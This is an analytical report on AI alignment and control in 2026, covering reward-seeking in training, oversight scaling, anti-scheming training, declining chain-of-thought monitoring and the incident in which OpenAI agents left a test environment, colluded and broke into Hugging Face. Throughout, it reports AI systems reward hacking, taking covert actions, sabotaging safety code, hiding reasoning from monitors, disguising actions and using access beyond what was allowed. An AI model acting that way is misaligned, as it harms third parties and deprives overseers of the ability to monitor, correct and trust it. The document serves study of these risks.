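If k × g is 0.05, a behaviour that begins at 1% takes about 92 batches to reach 50%. One that begins at 0.01% is a hundred times rarer but takes about 184 batches, only twice as long. So testers could easily miss a bad habit before reinforcement learning begins, and it could still be common by the end if it scores slightly better than honest work.

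Developers can also use the equation before training starts. Beam's developers fitted the constant on one run and used it to predict how much each part of the reward would rise in 318 runs. The predictions correlated with the results at 0.79. Measurements from before reinforcement learning also predicted whether a given reward would amplify or suppress a misbehaviour, though this helps only with misbehaviour that somebody has thought to measure.

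Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (2026), by Teun van der Weij and colleagues, offers a formal framework for measuring the training pressures that make traits more common. Such measurements could test arguments that researchers have so far made mostly in words. For example, *Physics of RL*, which analyses a mathematical toy model, proposes that more varied training makes reward-seeking more likely to emerge, because trying to please the grader can earn reward in every type of task, while a narrow trick works in only a few.

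A made-up example shows why. Suppose a model has learned a trick that works in only one type of task, and the trick starts out 100 times as common as reward-seeking, which works in every type. Suppose also that a full training run multiplies the frequency of any strategy that always earns reward by 10,000, relative to behaviour that never does. If the same amount of training is split evenly among several types of task, the trick earns reward only during the share spent on its own type.

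| Types of task | Growth of the trick | Growth of reward-seeking | Reward-seeking compared with the trick at the end |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10,000-fold | 10,000-fold | 100 times rarer |
| 2 | 100-fold | 10,000-fold | Equally common |
| 4 | 10-fold | 10,000-fold | 10 times as common |
| 10 | 2.5-fold | 10,000-fold | 40 times as common |

Varied training is the usual cure for tricks that work only on narrow tasks, but it can favour reward-seeking. A reward-seeker that correctly guesses what the grader wants scores as well as a model with the right values, so training doesn't penalise it. In the toy model from *Physics of RL*, reward-seeking can start out even rarer and still dominate by the end if the training is diverse enough.

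The theory doesn't imply that training always produces reward-seeking, because varied training also favours sincerely trying to do what the developers intend, which works across all types of task too. Reward-seeking scores better only where the grader's scores don't match what the developers intend. Better graders should therefore slow the development of reward-seeking, but they get harder to build as models take on work that people struggle to judge.

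### Weaker overseers and stronger models

People can't personally check everything a superintelligence does, so a leading proposal is to have weaker AI systems supervise stronger ones. *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight* (Engels, 2025) measures how well this works as the capability gap grows. It treats oversight as a game between two players and rates them on the Elo scale from chess, where the difference between two ratings predicts how often each player wins. A chess player rated 400 points below an opponent can expect to score about one point in every 11 games.

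The study used four games. In Mafia, players try to work out who among them is secretly on the other side. In Debate, models argue for opposing answers in front of a weaker judge. In Backdoor Code, the overseer looks for a flaw that the other player has hidden in a program. Wargames simulates a conflict. Greater general intelligence improves a player's rating in a game only within a certain range, because the weakest models can't play at all and the strongest gain nothing from being more intelligent.

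Engels also analysed nested oversight, in which a trusted model checks a somewhat stronger one, which then becomes the trusted model and checks the next. With a gap of 400 points in general capability between the first overseer and the final system, it succeeded at these rates:

| Game | Success rate of nested oversight |
|---|---|
| Debate | 51.7% |
| Mafia | 13.5% |
| Backdoor Code | 10.0% |
| Wargames | 9.4% |

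The rates fall further when the supervised system is even stronger. Adding steps makes each one easier, but one failure can break the whole chain. For a four-step chain to succeed 90% of the time, each step has to succeed about 97% of the time.

These figures are bad news for anyone who hopes that a chain of overseers can reach superintelligence unaided. But they come from stylised games, and a real overseer could also run the stronger model many times, restrict its access or inspect its internal workings. The large difference between Debate and the other games also suggests that the design of the game matters a lot. Unfortunately, the overseer failed nine times in ten at finding hidden flaws in code, a task closer to what companies need when AI agents write their software.

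### Training that improved behaviour

Other experiments greatly improved models' behaviour by changing their training. Schoen and colleagues (2025), in *Stress Testing Deliberative Alignment for Anti-Scheming Training*, taught OpenAI models to read and reason about a written policy before acting. The policy forbade covert actions, such as secretly breaking a rule or withholding important information. Across 26 kinds of test that differed from the training, o3's rate of covert action fell from 13% to 0.4%.

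One round of training cut the rate of covert actions thirtyfold, to 0.4%, in tests designed to elicit them. The remaining rate still matters for an agent that does a lot of work. If each of 1,000 tasks carried an independent 0.4% risk, the chance of at least one covert action would be about 98%. Everyday tasks should carry a lower risk than these tests, but companies run far more than 1,000 everyday tasks.

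The models also often reasoned that they might be in a test. They took fewer covert actions when the researchers made them more aware of this, and more when the researchers made them less aware. Some of the improvement may therefore come from the models getting better at noticing tests. Højmark and colleagues add that, according to preliminary evidence from the same study, the training carried over significantly less well when a model was more aware of its graders during training.

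In *Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Production RL* (2025), MacDiarmid and colleagues at Anthropic gave a model documents about ways to cheat on coding tasks, then trained it on real tasks from Anthropic's training where cheating was possible. Once the model learned to cheat, it also began to misbehave in ways nobody had rewarded. In one test, it tried to sabotage code for safety research 12% of the time. Ordinary safety training for conversations made it behave well in them, but some of the misbehaviour persisted when it worked as an agent.

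The most effective remedy was to change the training instructions so that cheating counted as acceptable. The model still cheated on almost every task, but its misbehaviour elsewhere fell by 75% to 90%. This is likely because cheating against instructions teaches a model to break rules more generally, while cheating with permission doesn't. The method, called inoculation prompting, is cheap enough for any company to use. However, Højmark and colleagues describe it as a partial remedy and cite later work in which models still generalised in undesirable ways.

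In *Reinforcement learning towards broadly and persistently beneficial models* (2026), Jagadeesh, Arora and colleagues at OpenAI tried to instil good behaviour directly, rather than remove bad behaviour as these two studies did. They wrote realistic conversations that tested traits such as honesty, fairness and openness to correction. They mixed a small amount of this material into ordinary reinforcement learning and compared the resulting model with one that had the same amount of training without it.

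The model with the extra material did better on 44 of 53 tests of deception, reward hacking, harmful advice and other problems. If the material made no difference and the tests were independent, a result that lopsided would come up about once in a million tries. The tests overlap, so the true odds are less extreme, but chance is still a poor explanation. Even training on health conversations alone improved the model's behaviour in unrelated areas. This surprised the team at first, although they already knew that bad health data could make a model misbehave broadly.

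The improvement was also fairly robust. Prompts that asked the model to adopt a harmful persona had less effect on it, while helpful instructions worked as well as before. It also resisted further training on bad medical advice better than a comparison model did. But the comparison model had gone through no reinforcement learning, so this resistance may have come from reinforcement learning in general rather than from the beneficial material.

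Samyani and Jozdien (2026), in *Beneficial Trait RL*, repeated the main experiment with open models and their own data. GPT-OSS-20B showed the same broad improvement after only 100 steps of reinforcement learning, but the results from two other models were much weaker. Samyani and Jozdien suspect that their training data wasn't good enough for those two models, and that newer models have less room to improve. So the method can work outside OpenAI, but developers can't yet expect it to work on every model.

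None of these improvements can rule out reward-seeking, because a model that was very good at guessing what graders want would also score well on 44 tests. The experiment from Højmark and colleagues would help most here. In it, researchers change the grader's supposed preferences and check whether the good behaviour continues.

### The decline of chain-of-thought monitoring

Developers could trust good test results more if they could see why a model behaved well. *Chain of Thought Monitorability* (2025), whose authors include researchers from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Meta, called monitoring models' written reasoning promising but imperfect. Pachocki, a co-author, describes such monitoring as OpenAI's main bet for checking whether alignment methods work. OpenAI tries to reward a model for its results without scoring the reasoning behind them. The model then has no direct incentive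 in training to leave bad intentions out of its written reasoning.

In December 2025, reading a model's reasoning still looked like a fairly effective way to catch misbehaviour. OpenAI's *Evaluating chain-of-thought monitorability* (2025) reported that it can catch far more than watching the model's actions and answers alone. The paper also found that models were generally easier to monitor when they reasoned for longer, and that reinforcement learning at the scale then in use had done little to make them harder to monitor.

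Nine months later, Pachocki wrote that OpenAI's evaluations showed it could rely on this monitoring less and less. He gives three causes:

- Models increasingly mix their reasoning with using tools and communicating with people and other AI systems. OpenAI has to supervise many of those interactions, so it can no longer keep its training as cleanly separate from the reasoning.
- Models are getting better at reasoning about their own reasoning and at manipulating it.
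- Better pretraining makes models much smarter even when they don't write out any reasoning.

The effect of better pretraining may be the hardest to avoid, because it comes from the same progress that OpenAI's loss curve shows. If a model can work out a plan without writing anything down, what it writes can be entirely honest and still leave out the plan. OpenAI could supervise fewer of a model's conversations, though that would have drawbacks, but no company is likely to give up better pretraining.

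Anthropic has already found signs that its models reason about graders without writing that reasoning down. Højmark and colleagues report that a monitor of Claude Opus 4.8's internal activity detected awareness of a grader in about 5% of the training episodes Anthropic sampled, even where neither the prompt nor the model's written reasoning mentioned grading. In a later model, Claude Fable 5, such unwritten reasoning increased during training.

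These findings also suggest a possible replacement for chain-of-thought monitoring, since monitors with access to a model's internals detected what its text left out. Pachocki hopes to combine the two kinds of monitoring and doesn't consider the problems insurmountable. He gives no figures for the decline, so outsiders can't tell whether chain-of-thought monitoring will remain useful for one year or five. He expects confidence in monitoring to increasingly constrain AI progress in general, which would improve the time margin if companies respected that constraint but reduce it if they ignored it.

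### AI systems that work on alignment

The pace of alignment research could change greatly if AI systems did most of it. One of the most concrete results so far is in *Training Alignment Auditors via Reinforcement Learning* (Rosu and Wang, 2026), published on Anthropic's alignment science blog. Rosu and Wang trained a small model, Claude Haiku 4.5, to investigate other models and find behaviour that researchers had hidden in them.

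In their first two attempts to train an auditor to find misaligned behaviour, the auditor developed misaligned behaviour itself. They rewarded one auditor for how concerning its findings were and the other for whether it had uncovered the hidden behaviour. Both reward-hacked, by manufacturing alarming findings or by stating conclusions they hadn't established.

Rosu and Wang then had a judge compare two investigations of the same target and reward the better one. They also used targets with nothing to hide for half of the training, to teach the auditor not to raise false alarms. After three passes through the training data, the small model scored 72.7 for audit quality, compared with 68.0 for the much larger Claude Opus 4.6. The small model avoided false alarms almost perfectly. Its investigations also became about as realistic as the larger model's, which matters if models behave differently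 when they recognise a test.

A cheap model that audits as well as an expensive one lets a company run many more audits for the same money. But Rosu and Wang had planted the hidden behaviours themselves, so they knew the right answers and could tell when the auditor was making things up. Nobody has the right answers for a frontier model's real intentions. People also had to notice the reward hacking and invent the fix, which fits METR's finding that models are still poor at designing useful AI evaluations. For now, AI seems to speed up well-defined parts of alignment research more than it helps decide what to try next.

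Pachocki says that OpenAI gives automated alignment research priority over, for example, making its models better at mathematics, and that progress in alignment has usually been closely linked to progress in AI generally. Chain-of-thought monitoring, for instance, became possible only once models could reason in writing. This is some evidence that a pause in AI progress would also slow safety research, but little evidence of how much, since researchers could spend years studying models that already exist.

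### Whether the remedies are keeping pace

The most direct test of whether alignment methods keep up would be to compare each new frontier model's alignment with its predecessor's. Jagadeesh and colleagues did something like this for three OpenAI models. Scores for beneficial traits rose substantially from o3 in April 2025 to GPT-5 Thinking that August, and to GPT-5.5 Thinking in April 2026.

GPT-5.6 Sol then did badly on a different measure. According to Højmark and colleagues, METR detected a higher rate of cheating in GPT-5.6 Sol than in any other public model METR had tested with the same setup. Pachocki says that its successor, GPT-6 Astra, is "significantly better aligned" and credits methods that OpenAI had been developing for a long time. His essay gives no figures, and GPT-5.6 Sol's high rate of cheating made it easy to improve on. So alignment at OpenAI has probably improved over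 18 months, but not steadily, and no single measure covers the whole period.

Pachocki himself isn't confident that this is fast enough, and warns that alignment that carries over to new situations may not improve sufficiently faster than general intelligence. He also describes a weakness in each of the two main kinds of alignment training. Developers can reward a model for good behaviour, which works very well on average but depends on what the training covers. In an incident involving the AI company Hugging Face, for example, OpenAI's agents kept to one of their limits but broke the spirit of others. Developers can also build on the good behaviour that a model picks up from text in pretraining, but if the model then trains hard on very difficult goals, it can learn to distort its well-meaning thoughts to fit whatever achieves those goals.

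Every experiment described here also used models far weaker than the ones people worry about most. Apollo Research's *Apollo Update May 2026* (2026) says that tests of current models can't show what the next generation will do. Apollo now treats such tests as its second priority and mainly studies how models' behaviour changes with larger-scale training and greater awareness of their situation. This seems sensible, because a trend across four snapshots is better evidence about a fifth than one very thorough test of the fourth, though even a trend can break when a model acquires a new ability.

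One such ability, reasoning about how one's actions might influence later training, may already be emerging. Højmark and Newman (2026), in *GLM-5.3 Sometimes Considers How Train-Time Actions Shape Future Behavior*, noticed that GLM-5.3 occasionally did this without being prompted. In their examples, the model seemed to be trying to protect goals that it thought its developers shared. But a model with bad goals would need the same kind of reasoning to deliberately behave well until training ended. Alignment training that works on models without this ability might therefore fail on models that have it.

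The remedies therefore seem to be keeping up with misbehaviour that developers already know how to detect, and sometimes they reduce it sharply within months. But detection is getting harder, because models are getting better at recognising tests while their written reasoning is becoming less informative. This delays a usable solution even if the training methods are sound, because developers would have no good way of knowing that the methods had worked. It would help considerably to repeat the experiment from Højmark and colleagues on each new frontier model after its safety training. If finished models sided with the grader less and less as they became more capable, that would be much stronger evidence of progress than any number of good scores on ordinary tests.

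## Safety incidents and reports from inside AI companies

In July 2026, AI models that OpenAI was testing left their test environment and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts open-source AI models and datasets. Because nobody had designed the break-in as an experiment, it also tested how well people detect and respond to a failure of control, and nobody at OpenAI noticed it for more than a week.

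### How people found out

Most of these dates come from OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026).

| Date in 2026 | What happened |
|---|---|
| Late May | An OpenAI team notices an agent exchanging messages with others and reaching the internet, both against the rules |
| 5–8 July | OpenAI repairs an internal system that its agents had overloaded, then resumes testing |
| 11–13 July | Agents break into Hugging Face |
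| 16 July | Hugging Face discloses the attack without knowing its source |
| 19–20 July | An alert leads OpenAI to the agents and, a day later, to the connection with Hugging Face |
| 21 July | OpenAI publicly admits that its models were responsible |
| 18 August | TIME reports that OpenAI has paused frontier training |
| 26 August | OpenAI publishes its full account |

OpenAI's alert came eight days after the intrusion began. By then Hugging Face had found the intruder and told the public. OpenAI learned of the connection almost by accident. *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack* (Willison, 2026) reports that OpenAI asked Hugging Face to cancel some login credentials and heard that Hugging Face had already cancelled them because somebody had used them in the attack.

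AI companies' usage policies blocked Hugging Face's own forensic work on the attack until it turned to open-weight models that it could run itself. Alexander Martin, a reporter for The Record, wrote that it was unclear whether OpenAI would have identified the attack otherwise.

The missed warning in May was a failure of communication. One team had seen the agents break the rules, but the people who dealt with the overloaded system in July did not understand what that meant, so they repaired it and restarted the tests. OpenAI concedes that some early signals should have led it to act sooner. Better communication between the teams might have stopped these agents, though a better training method might also have produced better-behaved ones.

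Once OpenAI found out, it stopped the tests and restricted access to the main model. People could still switch the system off, but for eight days they didn't know they needed to. The incident was a loss of control under the European Union's definition, but not under the International AI Safety Report's, because people had a clear way to regain control.

### Disclosure and the pauses

OpenAI (2026) called the event "an unprecedented cyber incident" in its first statement and promised a technical report. Others in the industry wanted details sooner, according to Fortune's *AI executives demand OpenAI release more details* (2026). ITPro's *Hugging Face CEO calls for ‘radical transparency’ in wake of OpenAI attack* reports a similar request from Clement Delangue, the CEO of Hugging Face, which OpenAI's agents had attacked. The security expert Marcus Hutchins told Straight Arrow that the statement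 was "a PR announcement first and a mea culpa second" (*Publicity stunt or Mea Culpa?*).

Five weeks later, OpenAI published a 37-page technical report, and METR and Redwood Research published 91 pages of their own on the same day, according to Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026). OpenAI was unusually candid about an embarrassing failure, though it could hardly have said nothing once the victim was involved.

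Heath (2026), in *OpenAI Is Slowing Down Its AI Training*, reported in August that OpenAI had also slowed down, pausing frontier training efforts and moving resources to safety. The pause covered reinforcement learning on the latest models OpenAI meant to sell, but the company kept smaller experiments going. Its largest planned run was still on hold when the full account came out.

In September a research model got limited internet access through a configuration error, and OpenAI paused training of its most capable models for a second time. BNN Bloomberg's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026) reports that the company had teams of AI agents try to break out of its test environments, fixed the flaws they found and resumed training on 1 October. So the pause lasted weeks at most. Stopping training for five weeks adds about a tenth of a year to the time margin,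 if safety work continues at full speed during the pause.

Some of the new rules look useful. When a monitor raises one of the most severe alerts, OpenAI now expects staff to stop the activity unless they can show within 30 minutes that the alert is false. The company also requires chain-of-thought monitoring whenever its strong models use tools in reinforcement learning or evaluations, but its chief scientist says OpenAI can rely on that method less and less.

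### Tens of thousands of incidents

In late September, OpenAI, Anthropic and outside security researchers were investigating tens of thousands of incidents, according to *Top AI companies probing tens of thousands of security incidents* (Mills, 2026), an Axios report based on unnamed sources. An incident here is any step by a frontier model that outside evaluators would consider problematic. This very broad category includes escapes from test environments and hijacked websites, but also successful and failed attempts to get around a monitor.

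Some incidents came from tests in which the companies were trying to make the models misbehave, and others happened in the real world. Most had caused no known real-world harm, and Mills describes them as comparable to cases OpenAI had just disclosed. In one of those cases, agents leaked 53 images belonging to ChatGPT users, and in another, they breached an Australian government website. These incidents are bad, and a person who did the same might well end up in court, but they are far less serious than harm people couldn't recover from.

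The count means little without the total number of runs. Thirty thousand incidents would be one in every ten runs if the models ran 300,000 times, but one in every 10,000 if they ran 300 million times. Mills says only that the companies do hundreds of thousands of test runs "or more".

Anthropic has published figures that come closer to showing how often such incidents happen. After OpenAI's admission, Anthropic searched its own records and found three cases in which a Claude model got into another organisation's real systems, described in *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations*. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) adds a fourth, from January, which the first search had missed. The company then scanned about 481 million transcripts, had Claude review the 9.2 million that showed signs of internet access, and found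 no further cases as serious as those four.

Four cases in 481 million transcripts is about one in 120 million. But the first search covered only the roughly 141,000 transcripts in which Anthropic believed Claude could have reached the internet during a hacking test. Three of the cases were among these, a rate of about one in 47,000. The second rate is more than 2,500 times the first, and neither is obviously the right one. All four cases required both a hacking task and an internet connection that was there by mistake, since Claude had been told it was in a simulation without internet access. A worried reader would want to know how often those two conditions occurred together, but nobody has published that figure.

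Anthropic's four and the Axios figure of tens of thousands also count different things. Anthropic looked for cases as serious as unauthorised access to outside systems, while the Axios figure includes failed attempts to get past a guardrail. People can therefore make the situation sound alarming or reassuring by accurately quoting only one of the figures.

Public knowledge of incidents also depends on who looks for them and who reports them. Hugging Face's disclosure made OpenAI's almost unavoidable, and OpenAI's prompted Anthropic's. *OpenAI hid AI agent hijacking of German wiki forum for weeks* (Collins, 2026) reported another case that OpenAI had kept quiet. By late October, the company had told more than 100 organisations about unauthorised activity by its agents, according to BNN Bloomberg. *Safety testers find more examples of OpenAI, Anthropic models hacking during testing* (Axios,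 2026) reports that the UK AI Security Institute documented 19 unsanctioned actions by the two companies' models in its own tests. A company that never searches its transcripts will have no incidents to disclose, so a rising count partly reflects more searching.

### What staff say about unreleased models

Two months later, *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe* (Mills, 2026) cited more than two dozen sources familiar with debates inside the two companies. They said that both companies have models far more powerful than their public ones, that these models have been difficult or impossible to contain or control in internal tests, and that many employees no longer believe they can be safely released. Some think the problem is fixable, while others want the companies to stop training new models. Several employees said their executives were out of touch with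 how severe the risks are.

OpenAI replied that it had adopted new safety requirements that could slow its releases. Anthropic said it might slow down or hold back even to its own disadvantage, and that it had delayed pretraining a recent model to improve security. In the replies as Mills reports them, neither company disputed that the models have been hard to control.

Anthropic also said that "keeping a model internal doesn't make it safe". This is right, and it weakens the case for keeping the strongest models for internal use only, a compromise that staff at both companies are discussing. The model that did most of the damage at Hugging Face was a research prototype that OpenAI never meant to release.

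Two dozen sources is a lot for a news story, and these people have seen models that outsiders haven't. But they are anonymous, so readers can't tell how many ran the tests themselves and how many heard about them secondhand. Worried employees also have more reason to call a reporter than contented ones do. "Many employees" is an impression that could mean 5% of the staff or 60%. Either company could measure the share with an anonymous survey and publish the results.

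The sources' claim that advanced models hide their reasoning, or write a misleading version of it for the monitors, has some support elsewhere. Anthropic had already found models leaving thoughts about graders out of their written reasoning, though that is milder than inventing a false account.

### Is control already failing?

Cotra (2026), one of the outside investigators, writes in *The Hugging Face attack surprised me* that the attack was much worse than she had expected. She had imagined a few agents breaking out separately. The investigators found that about 1,200 agents, which OpenAI had meant to keep apart, had worked together on ways to cheat, and that 700 of them took part in the attack. Many put the group's aims ahead of their own tasks. In about 7% of the transcripts the investigators saw, agents had disguised some of what they were doing, mostly in small trials.

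Six months earlier, the typical known case of reward hacking was one agent tampering with one test. Cotra feels that the attack, compared with that, was more than halfway to a full AI takeover. She thinks that within another six months, agents will probably be able to keep a hidden operation running inside an AI company, and that it could spread from there as the company hands more of its work to AI.

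"More than halfway" is hard to assess because nobody has defined the scale. The six-month forecast is more definite and runs until about the end of February 2027. Even then it will be hard to check, because nobody will have found a hidden operation that succeeded.

Others see ordinary security mistakes. In Axios' *Humans are leaving the door wide open for AI hacking* (2026), the security executive Aviv Nahum calls the incidents at OpenAI and Anthropic "preventable security mistakes" and contrasts them with "autonomous rebellion". The companies had relaxed the models' safeguards to test how well the models could hack, and the models were still trying to complete the tests they had been given. Researchers quoted in Michigan Public's *Why did OpenAI's and Anthropic's AI models hack other companies?* (2026) say that companies that remove safeguards should do more to isolate the models.

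OpenAI's figures give this view considerable support. Re-running the tests with the instructions and software used in ChatGPT could reduce the models' tendency to break into infrastructure more than a hundredfold. Many agents were also stuck on tasks that may have had no solution. No OpenAI model had solved 198 of the test's 898 tasks, and those 198 made up 93% of the tasks that agents discussed with one another during the incident. Some agents refused to join in, citing ethical reasons. The intruders obtained only limited private data, but OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and other third-party impact from misaligned models* lists this as the most severe case the company has found.

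OpenAI also says that its current chain-of-thought monitors, which weren't running on these tests, would have alerted staff more than a day before the break-in. This is encouraging, but OpenAI had improved the monitors using what it learned from the incident, which makes this incident easier for them to catch than a new one.

If the two sides had to share one account, I would say that people made avoidable mistakes in July and the agents readily exploited them.

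Better security deals with the mistakes, but Cotra told Axios that security alone is a "losing battle" because agents with the same motives will be much more capable in six months (*AI's agent containment problem is getting harder*, 2026). Companies will also have to keep testing new models with the safeguards off to find out what the models can do. In each test, they could fail to isolate the model properly, as OpenAI did again in September.

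In a pilot review earlier in the year, outside reviewers METR and Redwood also found a flaw that could have let OpenAI's agents keep hundreds of their actions from being monitored, according to BNN Bloomberg. OpenAI says it has patched the flaws affecting its production safeguards, but the reviewers haven't verified this.

The claim that people found the failure, published it and acted on it is therefore mostly true, although the victim published first. But the agents were hardly hiding from people. Cotra notes that they were trying to fool an automated scorer, and could easily have tried to fool human investigators instead. Catching them is weak evidence that anyone would catch agents that did target investigators. A year with no reported incidents could mean either that the fixes had worked or that the agents had got better at hiding. Cotra doubts that people will get another warning this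 clear before it is too late.

The investigation had similar limits. The outside team spent six days at OpenAI and looked mostly at a single week of activity, although the first signs went back to May. The investigators had so much material that they relied heavily on AI agents to read it, including one that had taken part in the attack. They don't think that agent deceived them, but Axios reports that they cannot confirm this.

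METR has since set out what a fuller inquiry would cover. According to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations*, investigators would trace the behaviour to the training that reinforced it, check whether the developer's fixes address that cause, and find out whether the agents would have done something worse in other circumstances. METR thinks this could take weeks or months for a single incident.

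## How competing AI companies decide whether to slow down

An investigation that takes weeks or months helps only if the company waits for the results before training its next model. Many people doubt that any company would wait, because its competitors might not. This is the claim that people have time but will not use it, applied to the few frontier companies. In September 2026 the four biggest of them endorsed a slower pace, so anyone can now compare what their leaders said with what the companies did.

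### The race as a game

Russell thinks the companies' CEOs are in a prisoner's dilemma, as Gardels reports. The name comes from a story about two prisoners, each of whom does better by betraying the other, although both would do better if both kept quiet. Here is a version with two AI companies and made-up payoffs, where a higher number is better for the company:

| | B pauses | B races |
|---|---|---|
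| **A pauses** | 3 each | A gets 1, B gets 4 |
| **A races** | A gets 4, B gets 1 | 2 each |

If company B pauses, company A gets a payoff of 3 by pausing and 4 by racing. If B races, A gets 1 by pausing and 2 by racing. Racing is better for A whatever B does, so game theorists call it a dominant strategy, and the same is true for B. Both companies therefore race and get 2 each, although they would each get 3 if both paused. This can happen even if neither CEO is reckless or wrong about the danger. Both already agree that a joint pause would be better, so persuading them of that doesn't help.

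A penalty on racing can change the result. Suppose a regulator, a court or angry customers reduce the payoff from racing by 1.5. Racing is then worth 2.5 if the other company pauses and 0.5 if it races, while pausing is still worth 3 and 1, so pausing is better whatever the other company does. Any penalty above 1 is enough, because racing was ahead by 1 in both cases. A reward of more than 1 for pausing would also work.

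The danger can also change the result, because a company that races alone and wins is still exposed to a system nobody can control. If that lowers the value of racing alone to 2.5, A should pause if B pauses (3 against 2.5) and race if B races (2 against 1). Both pausing and both racing are now stable outcomes, and which one happens depends on whether the companies trust each other to pause. If A thinks B will pause with probability q, pausing is worth 3q + (1 − q) to A on average and racing is worth 2.5q + 2(1 − q), so pausing is better only if q is above two thirds.

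More companies make this harder. If A has three rivals that decide independently, and it needs all of them to pause, each one has to be about 87% likely to do so.

Real companies also choose repeatedly, which makes a pause easier to sustain. Suppose that in the original dilemma, each company pauses until the other races, and then races forever. If A races, it gains one point now and loses one in every later round. That is worth it only if A cares less than half as much about each round as about the one before. If B needs two rounds to notice, A gains twice before it starts losing, and racing is worth it unless A values each round at 71% or more of the previous one. So a pause is more likely to hold if companies can catch each other cheating quickly. But the threat of future losses works only if there are later rounds, and a company may expect none if it thinks recursive self-improvement will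 give the first mover a permanent lead.

In all of these versions, a company gains when its rival pauses, whether or not it pauses too. A CEO who calls on everyone to slow down could therefore be sincere or could be planning to race. The statement alone doesn't show which, so actions that require the company to give something up are much better evidence.

### The calls to slow down

On 6 September Pachocki wrote in "An Alien Mind" that no company had solved alignment and monitoring well enough to keep scaling responsibly at maximum speed for much longer. He hopes voluntary slowdowns will become common until the industry has shared safety standards, which outside auditors, government agencies or international bodies could enforce. He also promised that OpenAI would "unilaterally withhold further scaling as needed". OpenAI decides when that is needed, and TechRepublic's *OpenAI Scientist Urges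 Safety Limits as AI Research Accelerates* (2026) notes that the essay announced no immediate slowdown.

Pachocki also describes the dilemma from inside OpenAI. The company focuses its research on recursive self-improvement because he believes this is the only way to stay at the frontier, but he stresses that he isn't saying a great acceleration would be the right thing for researchers to do collectively. In other words, racing is OpenAI's best move given what everyone else is doing, but the outcome may still be bad for everyone.

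Pachocki's strongest argument for continuing to train much smarter models quickly is that people will need powerful, aligned AI to secure critical computer systems and stop rogue agents. This is a serious argument, and it means a pause has drawbacks beyond lost profits. But any company can make it at any time, however fast it is moving, and Pachocki himself warns against letting it become an excuse for recklessness.

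Six days later, Dario Amodei, the CEO of Anthropic, went further. In *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026), he wrote that companies must slow the rate at which they make models more capable. His first reason was that AI had been advancing drastically faster since about the summer, mainly because it was helping to build its successors. His second was the attack on Hugging Face, which had shown him what a group of badly aligned agents would do. He worries that within six to 12 months, a similar group with greater abilities could take over the entire internet with a botnet, a network of hijacked computers.

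Amodei did not want a slowdown in 2023, when others called for one. Models were then too weak to deceive anyone or act coherently in the world, and he compares studying their dangers to studying human psychology by experimenting on bacteria. He thinks a delay would help more now, because another year or two before models reach critical levels could greatly reduce the risk if companies spend that time on alignment.

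His plan has three steps:

- Each frontier company gives outside evaluators, such as METR, roughly the access that employees have.
- Companies in democratic countries agree on safety standards and on limits to the rate of unchecked progress.
- Democratic governments try to coordinate with authoritarian ones.

Anthropic committed only to the evaluators. Evaluators don't slow anything down by themselves, but they could tell competitors whether a company is keeping its promises, and so provide some of the trust that companies need to slow down. Amodei compares the evaluators to the supervisors that regulators sometimes place inside banks.

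The four biggest AI companies endorsed a slower pace within a nine-hour period, according to *AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes* (Berkowitz, 2026). *Sam Altman, Elon Musk Back Anthropic CEO's Call to Slow AI Development* (Murphy, 2026) reports that OpenAI's CEO, Sam Altman, and Elon Musk, who runs SpaceX, both backed Anthropic's CEO, Dario Amodei. Altman also said OpenAI would match the commitment on evaluators, according to *Sam Altman backs Dario Amodei's call to slow down* (Constantin, 2026).

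Competition law generally stops rivals from agreeing to hold back their products, which makes it legally awkward for AI companies to slow down together. Amodei therefore wants the US government to grant an antitrust waiver. Before his essay, Alaga and Schuett proposed in *Coordinated pausing* that developers test their models for dangerous capabilities and coordinate a pause when a model fails.

Russell says that Amodei and Demis Hassabis, the CEO of Google DeepMind, both said in 2026 that they want to stop, but only if everyone else agrees to stop, which he calls unprecedented in the history of capitalism. Russell probably overstates what Amodei is now offering, which is to slow down alongside others. Amodei wrote in September that pacing does not mean halting training or technical progress. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (30 November 2026), he calls stopping or pausing AI development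 "both infeasible and undesirable", although he says Anthropic would stop if it came to believe that nobody could build AI safely.

### Common limits on training

Companies that want to slow down together have to agree on what to limit. In November, Pachocki proposed common limits based on log-perplexity and other measurements. Each limit would hold until researchers reached a concrete milestone, such as a successor to chain-of-thought monitoring. Developers would then set the next limit.

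On the day the proposal came out, Davidmanheim (2026), in *OpenAI proposes "common limits" for training, but*, objected that the two leading companies' log-perplexity figures aren't comparable. Log-perplexity is an average per token, and Anthropic's models split text into more tokens per word than OpenAI's do. Suppose the two companies' models predict a 1,000-word text equally well, each with a total error of 1,040. If one splits the text into 1,300 tokens and the other into 1,600, their averages are 0.80 and 0.65. A limit of 0.70 would stop the second company and let the first continue.

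Dividing the total error by the number of characters would solve this. Several OpenAI employees quickly replied that the adjustment was easy and that nobody had made a specific proposal yet. They are right about the arithmetic, but Davidmanheim was also making a point about trust, that a company acting in good faith shouldn't leave its competitors to explain why its rule needs adjusting to be fair. The companies would also need to test their models on the same text, and none of them could have trained on it, whereas OpenAI measured its models on its own code.

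A commenter on the post, Zach Stein-Perlman, raised more serious problems than the choice of unit. A company could deliberately make its model worse at predicting text while hardly reducing the capabilities it cares about. A limit on pretraining also would not restrict reinforcement learning. And researchers would keep finding better methods under the limit, so capabilities could jump as soon as the limit rose or somebody stole the methods. Stein-Perlman would rather cap the computing power that companies use for AI research, or make them wait before using a new model for that research. Davidmanheim thinks perplexity is harder to game than most measures but agrees that a limit on pretraining alone is not enough.

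No company has adopted a common limit. But OpenAI gave up some secrecy to make the proposal, since its figures show competitors where it stands. Mowshowitz quotes Kokotajlo thanking OpenAI for sharing more than Anthropic had. Anthropic published its own loss curve less than two weeks later. This may not have been a reply, but companies could build trust this way, by taking small steps that competitors can see and match.

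### Delays that companies actually made

Anthropic provides the clearest example of a voluntary delay. Lotz (2026) reports in *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay* that the company put off pretraining its next model by at least six weeks. It mainly wanted time to improve the model's alignment and to prevent theft of its weights, the numbers that make up a trained model. Anthropic's CEO, Dario Amodei, says no security incident forced the decision, and that six weeks is "very substantial" when the leading US companies are rarely more than a few months apart.

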